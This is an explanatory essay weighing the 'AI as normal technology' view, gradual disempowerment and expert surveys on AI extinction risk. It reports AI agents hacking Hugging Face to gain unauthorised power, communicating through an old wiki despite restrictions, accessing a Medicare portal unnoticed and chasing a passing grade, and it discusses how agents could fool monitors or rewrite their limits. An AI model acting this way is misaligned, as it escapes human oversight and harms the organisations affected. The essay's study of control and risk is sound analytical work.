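In AI 2027, people lose control of their future because officials trust an AI's advice and let it run more and more of the state. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think real organisations would hand over power much more slowly, and that people have many ways to keep it. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute.

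They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they expect AI to transform the economy too, though over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they don't think this requires drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They present this as a worldview and a prediction of the most likely course of events, not a proof. They don't cover military AI.

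### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no single scale of intelligence that covers animals, humans and future AI systems, although such a scale is common in arguments about superintelligence. They also think the concern should be power rather than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. They see AI as one more tool, so they would compare an AI system with people who also have AI, not with unaided people.

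Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But capability has to turn into power before people can lose control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from getting so much power.

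Suppose a hospital has an AI system that chooses drug doses better than any pharmacist. The system is very capable, but it has little power if it can only write recommendations in patients' files. The hospital would give it more power by connecting it to the drug pumps, without making it more capable.

The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this distinction. OpenAI meant to give its agents almost no power, but they gained more by hacking. Hacking is a capability that lets a system gain power nobody granted it, so the better AI systems become at hacking, the harder it is to keep capable systems from gaining power.

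Persuasion could do the same, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. An AI that talked people into giving to charity wouldn't refute this prediction, since people often give willingly. If they are right, a superintelligence would have less power over people than it has in many stories. But their prediction wouldn't rule out the scenario in AI 2027, where the officials believe they are acting in their own interests.

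### Why organisations might be slow to hand over decisions

A new AI method changes little until somebody builds a product with it, organisations buy the product and their staff learn to work differently. Each of these steps takes time. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity hardly showed up in the productivity statistics, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the whole building around production lines. Generative AI seems to have spread faster, since 40% of American adults used it in August 2024. But they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. (Those figures are now two years old.)

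Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, for example, become cautious when tools fail. The software company Epic sold them a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis yet.

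Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to protect people from misaligned systems. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then switch it off and redesign it, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

This is a good argument about systems that fail openly, but it is weaker when the failure looks like success, as it did to the shop owner. A system might also behave well in minor jobs because it was waiting for a more important one. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect lies, and that defences outside the system would remain if these methods failed. Anthropic's training experiment gives some support to both sides, since one kind of test missed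 the model's misbehaviour and another caught it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could turn out to be zero and that research may settle whether it is. A speculative risk in this sense needn't be small. Similarly, when astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, it was either going to hit or going to miss, and more measurements settled the question.

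Others doubt that the history of electricity is any guide. Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, says in Cybernews' *AI revolution fears grow as Oxford expert challenges hype* that comparisons with past revolutions give people a false sense of security, because AI differs in speed and scale. The history does seem more relevant to hospitals than to AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers, too, can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

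Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, although people often assume it does. Interest in the essay surged in 2025 when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. They wrote on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that anyone who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it.

### Control without alignment

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills. If an accountant must approve each payment before it goes out, she is a human in the loop. If the agent pays the bills by itself while she watches and can stop it, she is on the loop. If she doesn't see the payments until the quarterly accounts, she is out of the loop, because the money has gone before she can intervene.

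Narayanan and Kapoor don't think much of having a human in the loop for every decision. It removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the accountant starts approving everything without reading it or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They see this as one extreme. The other is to align the system and then trust it with decisions about safety. Between the two they list many other methods, most of them borrowed from engineering and computer security:

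- People can audit a system before using it, and again at intervals.
- Monitoring can call in a person when the system does something unusual.
- Circuit breakers can stop the system automatically when it crosses a set limit.
- Under the principle of least privilege, the system gets only the access its task requires.
- Designers can make its actions reversible.
- Simpler and more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones.

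The company could let its agent pay only approved suppliers, stop it automatically once it has spent £50,000 in a day, and hold each payment for 24 hours so that the accountant can cancel it. None of this requires the agent to care about the company. But the limits work only if the agent can't change them, and an agent that was good enough at hacking might be able to.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI, much as factory work came to include operating and monitoring machines. They think the market will drive most of this shift, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. But they acknowledge that markets can fail when harm is hard to trace to a particular product. When a self-driving car crashes, everyone can see which company made it, and that company suffers. Harm from social media is much harder to trace, and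 they say social media companies have arguably neglected safety.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

Outside defences such as email filters and secure software don't depend on the model's judgement, so they would hinder an attack whether a person directed it or an AI attacked for its own reasons. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a sales campaign from a fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to refuse bad requests will never be reliable. GTG-1002's operators exploited this weakness in Claude.

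This is part of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer it to non-proliferation, which means limiting who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models' weights. They expect such restrictions to need ever harsher enforcement, because the methods for building AI are already widely known and costs keep falling. Restrictions would also leave everyone dependent on a few models, and a flaw in one would then expose all its users, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

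In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the control of nuclear weapons. A country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Someone who wants a capable AI model faces no similar obstacle, and freely available models are only months behind the best. Narayanan and Kapoor would use those months to protect hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic biology, but they admit that the US government has done little of this so far. These protections need many organisations to act, whereas a government can restrict a few AI companies by order.

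Whether to spread AI widely depends on whether a superintelligence could be dangerous through its own goals. Spreading it makes sense if the main danger is people with too much power, but if the main danger is a system that nobody can control, spreading AI makes that system harder to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that promoting open models could "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". They still recommend doing it, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

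### What the 2026 incidents changed

In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. By then people knew of cases besides the Hugging Face one, including OpenAI agents that had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. AI safety researchers mostly saw these cases as a failure of alignment, while computer security experts mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions.

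Narayanan and Kapoor agree with parts of both. They say known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want companies to be legally responsible for what their agents do, and they want better tools, changes in how companies are run, and more research on control. They still think extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment.

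They also list their mistakes. In the 2025 essay, they wrote mainly about AI that organisations were already using and paid too little attention to what could go wrong while a company was still developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how uneven AI progress could be, with systems improving very quickly in some areas, such as hacking.

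The admission about basic precautions damages their case most, because the case depends more on whether organisations use methods of control than on whether those methods exist. OpenAI had more expertise and money than almost any other company, and it still went on testing after several warnings. A smaller company under more pressure might do worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the incidents support their prediction of continuity, because the public learned about "rogue" agents while these were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. Their argument has some merit. OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, along with a new system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. It also paused training twice, so people could evidently still intervene.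 But people mostly catch the agents that hide badly, so the public record would look much the same if a few others had hidden well.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by environmental policy writers for Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition". It still treats the danger as serious, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Whether the agents had volition matters less than it seems, because they pursued a passing grade for days either way.

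### LeCun's subservient machines

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that present language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, that people can design the systems that do reach it to be subservient, and that centralised control of AI is a greater danger than AI rebellion.

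Language models learn mainly by predicting text. LeCun thinks this leaves them with a poor grasp of the physical world and little ability to plan. He wants systems that learn how the world works, predict the results of different actions and choose the one that best meets the objectives people give them. Some of those objectives would be guardrails that the system couldn't ignore. He sees no reason why such a system would want to dominate anyone, since he doesn't consider a wish to dominate part of intelligence.

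If he is right about language models, superintelligence is probably further away than many people think. But the delay would not by itself make it less dangerous. Someone who fully accepted his first claim could still fear the systems he hopes to build.

The second claim is closer to the dispute. LeCun and Bostrom both think that great intelligence can go with almost any goal. LeCun concludes that engineers can choose a safe goal, while Bostrom worries that they will choose badly or that the system will end up with a different goal from the one they chose. LeCun's design might help with the second worry, since engineers would write the objectives down instead of relying on training to produce them. It helps less with the first, because a guardrail protects people only from the dangers its designers thought of. His system would also compare possible futures and pursue the best one, and the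 argument about power-seeking is strongest for agents of that kind. A guardrail against disabling the off switch, for example, would also have to cover indirect ways of avoiding shutdown.

The fear of centralised control is a fear of misuse. If most people get their information through AI systems that belong to a few companies, those companies could influence what everyone believes. LeCun therefore favours open models, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Open models make it harder for one group to dominate the rest, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. So acting on his third claim is safe only if the second is true.

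### How much can people watch?

People can stay in charge only if they know roughly what their AI systems are doing. AI companies are a hard test of this because they use the most capable agents before anyone else.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The percentage is rough because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, but the increase is large. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once.

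Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many actions those agents take or how many people check them, so these numbers are assumptions. Suppose each of the 30,000 agents takes one consequential action a minute, such as changing a program or starting an experiment, and 100 reviewers each check one action a minute. The reviewers would check 100 of every 30,000 actions, or about 0.3%.

If these people had to approve every action before it was taken, the agents could take only 100 actions a minute between them. The company would get the work of 100 agents and leave the other 29,900 idle. If the reviewers tried to keep all 30,000 agents working, they would have a fifth of a second for each action. So Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that approving every action either makes the automation pointless or becomes a formality.

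Reviewers could check actions at random instead of approving each one. If an agent needed 20 actions to do something harmful, there would be about a 6% chance that a reviewer saw at least one of them.

Monitoring software would do much better, because it can read everything and pass only suspicious actions to people. But it must rarely raise false alarms, because flagging even 1% of harmless actions would send the reviewers about 300 a minute, three times as many as they could check. Even a very good monitor could miss all 20 harmful actions if the agent had learned what the monitor looks for, since the monitor would then tend to make the same mistake each time.

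Narayanan and Kapoor's methods of control also include having agents ask for help when they are unsure. The agents at OpenAI didn't ask for help, which struck the journalist Ezra Klein in an interview quoted in *Fragments* (2026), a post on the software developer Martin Fowler's website.

Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect human work to shift towards specifying and overseeing what AI does. But it doesn't show that the agents are well supervised. Someone who steps in to help a stuck agent finish may never look at the parts that went smoothly. As agents improve, people will have fewer reasons to step in and will probably see less of the work.

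People can be late to find out what an AI agent has done. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody at OpenAI knew until August. OpenAI was much quicker to notice the agent that reached a public chatbot in September. This improvement suggests that better control is possible, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but it came only after the earlier failures.

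Having a person make the final decision doesn't help much if an AI supplies the facts. Rosen told Cybernews that the US nearly had a military confrontation with China over a ship that was supposedly carrying nuclear material. American forces were ready to board it when officials realised that an AI had made up the intelligence. If her account is right, people had the final decision but caught the error barely in time. Narayanan and Kapoor left this kind of military case out of their essay.

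### Losing control without a rebellion

All these methods of control depend on the people in charge wanting to use them. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people may give control away bit by bit, because each step makes sense to whoever takes it. They think this could end in an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system makes a sudden leap in ability or turns openly hostile.

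The argument starts with why institutions serve people. Laws and elections are part of the reason, but institutions also need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire, so those in power have to take some account of what workers and soldiers want. If AI systems do the work instead, institutions need people less, and people lose this influence even if every law stays the same.

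Competition drives the change in the economy. If a haulage company's managers take a day to approve new routes, while a rival lets an AI system do it in a second and charges less, the managers can copy the rival or lose their customers. Even if all managers refuse to copy their rivals, the companies that let AI make their decisions may take over the market by growing faster. For example, if those companies start with 5% of the market and their sales grow by 10% a year relative to everyone else's, they will have half the market after 31 years and 95% after 62. This will happen sooner if some managers do copy their rivals.

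Something similar could happen in politics. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content. If police officers might disobey an order, it can replace them with machines that won't. Elections may continue, but officials who rely on AI for advice and to run public services will find it hard to reject its recommendations.

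AI systems may come to write most news and entertainment, and keep many people company. The ideas and habits that spread will then be the ones AI systems pass on well, and these may not be good for people.

People normally use one of these institutions to correct another, for example by voting for a government that restrains companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this would get harder if human influence declined in all of them at once. Rich companies could lobby against the restraints, and voters might have gotten their views on those restraints from AI.

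Narayanan himself seems to expect part of this. According to *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he has described a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. A chief executive who could overrule the system but never did would have only formal control.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

One objection is that people would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose their power, pointing out that they all assume technical progress would continue uninterrupted. That is a lot to assume, because millions of people who were losing their jobs would probably strike, protest and vote for anyone who promised to stop it, and they would still have much of their power when they began. Governments might then restrict AI long before anyone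 had permanently lost control. But a country that restricted AI would see its rivals continue developing it, and the protests might fail if life was otherwise getting more comfortable.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that human work won't become superfluous. When machines take over a task, its price usually falls, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. They expect many of these new tasks to involve controlling AI. They also think companies will hesitate to give up too much control, because systems that nobody understands are unsafe. Both points are plausible for the next few decades, the period they try to cover. But the first offers little reassurance once AI also does the new tasks better, and neither does the second when the harm falls on someone other than the company that gave up control. They take slow damage to society seriously and think it matters far more than a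 takeover if AI is a normal technology, but they consider it unlikely to be existential.

A different objection is that people would still own the machines. A shareholder can replace an AI system that serves her badly, just as she can replace a manager, so she doesn't need a job to keep her influence. This argument works for people who own a lot, but most people own little besides their ability to work. Control might therefore pass to a small class of owners, which looks more like the dictator problem than a loss of human control. Even the owners would have to compete with one another, so perfectly loyal AI advisers might tell them all to delegate more to AI.

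The argument is also hard to test, because no single event would show that people had lost control. Researchers could still test parts of it by recording how often managers reverse an AI system's recommendation and whether those reversals were right, what share of national income goes to wages, and whether a hospital or tax office could keep working for a week with its AI systems switched off. If these measures held steady while AI became much more capable, the argument would look a good deal weaker. For now there are only small pieces of evidence, such as the study of doctors' skill at finding tumours.

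The whole scenario is therefore speculative, arguably more so than the danger of misaligned agents, which have at least broken into a real company. But if it is possible, then misuse and an AI's own goals are not the only two dangers. Nobody in the haulage market wants people to lose control of the economy, and every AI system in it may be doing exactly what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as caused by many AI systems rather than one.

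These dangers can also occur together. A misaligned system would have less need to hack or blackmail anyone if people had already given it control of what it wanted. A would-be dictator would find it easier to take over a state that no longer needed its citizens.

The remedies are different, however. Perfect alignment wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment if each system was aligned with an owner who had to compete. A perfect filter against malicious requests wouldn't prevent it either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places much of the work of prevention outside the AI systems, in how society adopts them and whether people can still meet their basic needs. People might well notice they were losing control, and the haulage manager could still switch off her own system. But her customers would go to a rival that had kept its system running, so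 the managers would have to act together, or a government would have to make them.

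## What surveys of experts show

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. Surveys can show how many researchers are near either extreme, and whether they worry more about misuse or about an AI's own goals. But surveys can't settle who is right, because nobody has observed a superintelligence and most experts could be wrong about one.

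The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, who also wrote the objections to the power-seeking argument. Her team writes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people to the 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them, after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

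The most quoted question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5%, so at least half of the researchers said 5% or more. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

The median doubled, which overstates the change because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 52 of 100 researchers say 5% and 48 say 10%, the median is 5%. If four of them then move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.2 percentage points. The actual mean rose by about two points, so researchers were probably a little more worried than in 2023, but not nearly twice as worried.

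The 2024 answers predate the blackmail experiment, GTG-1002's spying campaign and the attack on Hugging Face. AI Impacts also thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it recruits from.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

AI Impacts randomly gives each person one of three versions of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods lists the versions, which had these medians in 2023:

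- extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances, with no time limit: 5%
- the same outcome from human inability to control future advanced AI systems: 10%
- the same outcome from future AI advances within the next 100 years: 5%

Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the median answer was higher among the people who saw the narrower question.

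No respondents contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of the question. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the groups probably didn't differ much beforehand. The gap between the medians is partly due to respondents answering in round numbers. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Korzekwa and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such outcomes, depending on the wording. A median of 10% requires at least half of respondents to do so, so the 51% must come from the question about control, which reached that median by a margin of about one percentage point.

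Naming a cause may also have made a disaster easier to imagine. In a 1983 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within the year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave a higher probability, although any flood that fit its question would also have fit the first group's.

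These medians therefore can't show how much of the danger comes from loss of control. Dividing the second by the first would put loss of control at 200% of the risk. The question about control also doesn't isolate an AI's own goals, since somebody might free a system on purpose. The general question is broader still, as a respondent could be thinking of a takeover like Sable's, a war between countries with AI weapons, or a slow loss of human influence over the economy. AI Impacts accepts that it isn't clear which outcomes people have in mind, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of their answers.

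### Concern about misuse and about wrong goals

Another part of the survey is much more relevant to the dispute. AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern several possible developments in the next thirty years deserved. In 2024, Portfolio reports, about 70% thought that dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 46% for a powerful AI with wrongly set goals and 43% for an AI that causes a catastrophe.

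Many more researchers were seriously concerned about misuse than about an AI's own goals. But at most 54% of respondents can have thought misuse was the only danger, because the rest were seriously concerned about wrongly set goals. If the same people rated both scenarios, at least about 15% must have been seriously concerned about both, because the two percentages add up to more than 100.

The ratings don't show which danger researchers think is worse. The most common concern, shared by 83% of respondents, was AI making it easier to spread false information such as deepfakes, yet hardly anyone would consider a fake video worse than an engineered plague. Researchers probably gave higher ratings to harms that are already happening or expected soon, which would raise the ratings for misuse relative to dangers that require a superintelligence.

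The thirty-year limit has a similar effect. Half of the researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Someone thinking of the later date could be very afraid of a misaligned superintelligence and still not be concerned about the next thirty years.

People may also express concern about anything a questionnaire mentions. In a summary of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts noted that at least a third of respondents thought each of the eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, which makes a figure of 46% less striking.

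### Other ways of asking

Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, letting them answer in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that this doesn't refute AI Impacts' results, since somebody can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems from day to day. But the 3% figure does count against the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

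Grace thinks this survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, used weaker methods than her own survey did. Only 4% of the people contacted responded, and the researchers apparently left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Grace is not a neutral judge, but the low response rate justifies some caution about the 3% figure.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the rest of the group thought. The experts thought that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030.

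The study sets a much lower bar for a catastrophe than AI Impacts did, which partly explains why its results sound far more alarming. More than a million deaths would count, and so would more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The answers are still high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. But the risks aren't independent, and one disaster could count under several headings, so the experts didn't necessarily believe the overall chance was that high. They may also have given each risk a plausible number without considering what the numbers implied together.

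The experts then imagined that governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks. They still thought five risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power. None of these is specifically about an AI's own goals, although dangerous capabilities would be as useful to a misaligned system as to a criminal. The dangers from weapons, cyberattacks and centralised power come mostly from people. The experts therefore seem to have thought misuse would be hard to prevent even with sensible precautions.

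A more recent but much smaller poll supports the same conclusion. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of them thought the main risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. But 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

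The poll included only 103 people, so each percentage point is about one person. Some also seem to have understood the terms loosely. Almost 6% said superintelligence already existed, although the poll defined it as a system that greatly outperforms the best human experts in a wide range of fields.

CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) says that when it comes to nuclear war, many AI researchers see the danger in people, groups or countries using AI to destroy their enemies, rather than in AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity. It gives no count, but the claim agrees with the surveys. In every survey where researchers compared the two dangers, more of them worried about misuse, though a large minority also worried about the AI itself.

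### Who answers

Almost the same question about extinction or disempowerment has drawn very different answers from different groups:

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | about 50% | 50.5% |

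The Harvard audience answered before the event began, so the speakers hadn't yet influenced them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests several reasons for their high estimates, including a small change to the question and the rapid progress of AI since 2023. The most obvious reason is that people who attend an event about existential risk from AI are more worried about it than most. The same applies to the 59 leaders, since few people devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. Their estimates were higher even though their question covered only the years before 2100.

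Critics of AI Impacts think a milder form of the same bias affects its survey. One reader, commenting under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, objected that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI's risks and may not have opened a survey about them. Only 15% of those contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% replied in 2024.

Bias in who answered the 2023 survey would have to be strong to produce its median of 5%. If only a quarter of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more, they would have to be three times as likely as the others to take the survey to make up half of the respondents. Another reader of AI Impacts' summary replied that a threefold difference was implausibly large.

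AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking the bias is small. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the survey paid people to answer, so it also attracted some with no particular interest in risk. About 95% of those who started it finished, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also found some biases in the other direction. For example, people with a first degree from Asia were less likely to take part, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk.

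AI Impacts' best evidence against the charge that alarmed people produced the headline figure is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence because people who had hardly ever thought about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote fears about it. But these respondents also knew least about the question, so their guesses are presumably the least reliable forecasts.

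Critics have also complained about the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that they are framed around extinction. Grace replies that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Her reply weakens the suggestion that the whole survey is about doom, but respondents who had never considered human extinction still had to give a number when asked about it.

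### Estimates by individuals

Newspapers often quote individual researchers' estimates, which tend to be higher than the survey medians. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, estimated a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will drive humans extinct within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future.

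The question in the headline makes Hubinger's estimate look the same as the 10% median from AI Impacts' survey, but his estimate is much more pessimistic. The survey's general question has no time limit and counts disempowerment as well as extinction, while Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction within ten years. If the risk stayed the same each year, his figure would mean a chance of extinction of more than 1% every year and more than 27% over thirty years.

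In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings, gave no number but now sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

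Palisade Research, an AI safety group, interviewed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had published 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* appeared. One interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called this absurdly high. The interviewees know far more about advanced AI than most of AI Impacts' respondents, so their views deserve some weight. But they aren't a fair sample even of the staff at AI companies. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

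Money could bias the estimates in either direction. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a computer security researcher who advises OpenAI on frontier risks, told CityNews that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and that AI companies find them tempting because they help with recruitment. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. But an employee who thinks the danger is serious may keep quiet for fear of losing a well-paid job. A financial interest is a reason to examine someone's argument carefully, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right.

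### Why experts disagree

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put it at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

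Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out what explains such differences, and published the results in 2025. The experts fell roughly into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

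Many of the experts didn't know the arguments for those risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which is central to the power-seeking argument. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. Some of them might worry more if they learned the arguments. But people who are already worried may read more about AI safety, or people who read about it may pick up its conclusions along with its vocabulary. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

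People who know the arguments well still disagree, so ignorance of them can't be the only reason for disagreement. In an experiment published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The groups read each other's arguments and discussed them at length, but neither changed its estimate much.

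The two groups also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers might change their minds. Learning the answer to even one of the best questions they found would narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point, on average. They were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example by greatly reducing the population or making people miserable. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how quickly AI will become dangerous and whether society will have time to adapt. If so, an incident like the attack on Hugging Face may not bring the two sides much closer, because the sceptics may have expected AI systems to cause trouble long before they could cause a catastrophe.

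Individual experts are also unsure of their own predictions. The Institute has since set up a panel that regularly makes forecasts about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that only about half of the variation in these forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. So two experts who seem to disagree may each think the other could easily be right.

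The panel's experts disagreed widely even about matters far easier to check than extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts thought this at least 81% likely, and another quarter thought it 30% likely or less.

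### How much the numbers are worth

AI researchers have changed their predictions a great deal. In 2022, their median forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2060. That date moved to 2047 a year later and to 2042 by the end of 2024. Researchers may have been right to revise their forecasts as AI improved, but the earlier answers can't have been very reliable if one year of progress moved them by 13 years.

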